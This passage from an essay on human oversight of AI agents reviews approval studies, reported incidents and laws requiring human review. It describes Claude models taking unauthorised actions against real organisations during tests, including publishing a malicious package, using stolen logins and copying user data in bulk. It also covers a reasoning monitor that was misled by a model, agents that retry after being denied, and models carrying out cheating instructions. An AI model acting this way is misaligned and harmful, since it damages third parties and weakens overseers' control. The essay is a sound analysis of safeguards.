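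People did better when the requests described each action in plain words. Yan recruited 113 people who did not work in software and had them supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting that the user was travelling. People who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of these. They took about eight seconds per action, and the simulated day was too short to tire them much. Some of the actions they allowed may have seemed welcome, since 30 of 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

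Yan also tested standing rules, with which people decide in advance what the agent may do. Participants could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still made most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions.

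Not all these approvals amount to consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. It also notes that agents look for another route when someone denies a request, so a refusal may only lead to a second request.

### What a reviewer would have had to catch

In 2026, several AI agents did serious harm while no person was checking their actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic published a longer assessment. In each test, a model had to find information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The staff running the tests thought the model had no internet access, and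 its instructions stated this, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents only in July, by reviewing old records. The two organisations it reached first had not noticed anything.

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It reached the real internet at about the 30th action and had decided by the 69th to publish a harmful software package in a public library. It published the package about 1,300 actions later. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

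If each approval took 30 seconds, a person approving every action in the run would have needed almost 16 hours. A rule that a person must approve anything the agent publishes would have required only a few decisions, because the model published three versions of the package. But the reviewer would also have had to realise that the library was real. Someone who believed that the test was sealed off might have approved the request as a clever move in an exercise.

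One clue was that the model had looked for money to pay for a phone number to register an account. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test. That is plausible, though a reviewer who saw only the final request would have missed the clue.

The model's written reasoning would not have helped a reviewer, because it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later tested an automated monitor that reads such reasoning, and the monitor missed this incident because it accepted that description. A reviewer therefore needs facts from outside the agent, such as whether a connection is live.

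Approval at the start would have been a weak safeguard too. In reruns, Anthropic reminded the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

A rule requiring human checks only for irreversible acts would not have been enough either. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. The model deleted records, which the rule would cover, but it also copied user data in bulk. Copying leaves the original untouched, so the rule could easily fail to cover it.

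Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it is not always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

### People and machines asked to cheat

Dishonest schemes used to need human helpers, some of whom refused. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much less often machines refuse.

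In one experiment, people reported ten die rolls and earned as many cents for each as the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine exact rules for what to report, about 75% were. When they could instead turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers counted even one notch towards profit as partial cheating. But people did seem readier to cheat when they didn't have to state it explicitly.

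The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine helpers. They requested cheating from machines no more often than from humans. Another 975 people acted as the human helpers and earned more if they followed their instructions. The machine helpers were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In a similar experiment on taxes, participants earned money for a task, and 35% of the earnings they declared went to the Red Cross. Across the two experiments, people carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%.

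Warnings helped, but general reminders about honesty usually had little effect. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's request. A company can't easily write such a ban for every dishonest task its customers might think of.

The models are old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how often current models comply. The human rates may not carry over to a workplace, because helpers gave up only a few cents by refusing, whereas an employee may risk a job.

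When a scheme needs several people, even modest resistance from each can make it unlikely that all of them will comply. If each helper complies 40% of the time and they decide independently, three helpers will all comply about 6% of the time. Replacing them with one AI agent that complies 95% of the time removes nearly all of that protection. Real organisers do better than 6% because they can pick willing helpers and replace those who refuse, but searching for willing helpers takes time and risks exposure.

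### Whether a model's refusal can replace a person's

A model can refuse either by declining a task itself or by blocking another agent's actions. Claude Code's automated check does the latter, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. Its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. Unlike an employee, it cannot lose a salary for refusing, and it can check 100,000 actions a day.

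Adding human reviewers to the check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the reviewers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that it missed. For routine commands, automated refusal therefore seems better than relying on a tired person to refuse.

Automated approval is less reliable against someone who keeps trying. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking users for confirmation doesn't work, but he points to the 11% that got through and worries most about hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 69%. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which limits the number of attempts but leaves the decision to a user who may be in the habit of approving.

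Someone whose scheme needs ten clerks has to persuade ten people, each with their own conscience, whereas an argument that persuades one copy of a model will probably persuade the rest. Whoever controls the model can also change what it refuses for every user at once, and people can choose another model, including an open-weight one with its refusals removed.

A person who refuses to help with a harmful act may also warn somebody, whereas an agent's refusal usually just ends the conversation. The agent's provider may still record the refusal and investigate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted surveillance, fraud and other operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Such enforcement, like rate limits, works only on the provider's own service.

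The security tests suggest that an easy way to make refusal more likely is to tell the model it may stop. In one of the incidents, a research model stopped attacking after it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran the episode from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when its instructions said that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every rerun that began where its intended target had gone offline. Staff also object more readily when they have a safe way to do it.

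Refusal by a model can therefore replace refusal by a bored reviewer well, but it is a poor substitute for refusal by a magistrate or an independent doctor, because someone who wants to do harm can usually choose which model to use but not which magistrate to ask.

### What the law requires

Most laws that require human involvement concern decisions about people, and few mention agents. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly serious effects. An automatic loan refusal is one example. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for a human to step in.

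Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. European regulators say that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation might count as the decision if staff nearly always accept it. But Article 22 probably doesn't cover an agent that only finds out who wrote an anonymous post, because identifying someone isn't a decision about them. And if a human steps in only on request, the person harmed has to act first, as people did under Robodebt.

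Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a general duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act does not require anybody to approve each action, which allows both sensible and weak designs. Most of these duties start in December 2027, as does the two-person rule for face matches, but those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028.

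Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce health insurance coverage on the ground that care is not medically necessary. Software may still approve care by itself. The law therefore slows only decisions that hurt the patient, and an insurer that wants to deny more claims needs more clinicians.

But the law sets no minimum time for a denial. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

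Some newer rules are meant to prevent this kind of rubber-stamping. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review denials personally, using independent judgement. Californian privacy regulations that apply from January 2027 define human involvement in important decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the power to change the result. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, allows more fully automated decisions, provided that people can contest them and ask for human intervention.

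In January 2026, Singapore's government released its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to require a person's approval at set checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible acts, and to keep auditing whether the oversight works. This approach fits the evidence better than requiring approval for every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a separate document, says that oversight of each action is "already showing strain". It also cites a Google DeepMind warning that attackers may deliberately tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

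### Confining human steps to acts that affect others

Requiring a human step reduces the time people save by using agents. An agent that could work all night has to wait until morning for an answer. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check complete about 25% more code changes, although keen users may have been more productive anyway. The company opposes any law requiring people to approve every action, arguing that this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and its own experiment supports that claim.

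Human steps need not take much time if they are rare and well placed. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible. If only irreversible actions needed approval, one reviewer could handle the 800 in every 100,000 in under seven hours. Human checks can also save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points made tasks about 14% faster, and 81% of participants preferred it.

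The 0.8% figure comes from a model's classification of traffic in which about half the actions concerned software. It also measures irreversibility, which is a poor guide to who gets hurt. An email to a customer can't be recalled but is usually harmless. Someone who runs an agent on their own files mostly risks their own work, and can reasonably decide to skip the checks.

The case for a required human step is much stronger when an agent's act can harm somebody who never agreed to the risk. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that permissions should specify the people affected as well as the files or accounts. Access to a shared calendar, for example, would not let an agent cancel another person's meeting. The agent would do low-risk work without interruption but ask for approval before its first consequential change, showing exactly what it was about to do.

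In such cases the user is often the wrong person to ask for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody review an action they benefit from. It also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and testing them with planted errors. Requiring a magistrate to approve a warrant follows the same principle. Independent review is harder to arrange for private searches, because somebody has to pay the reviewer, who also learns what people are searching for. A woman looking up a violent former partner might not want to explain her search to a stranger.

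A person or system also has to recognise which acts affect others. Yan tested a model that sorted agents' tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting things. When a rule was meant to block a whole category, the model let through 14% of the tools in it and blocked 4% of those outside it. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The task is easier for the operator of a website that holds personal records, who already knows which pages are about people.
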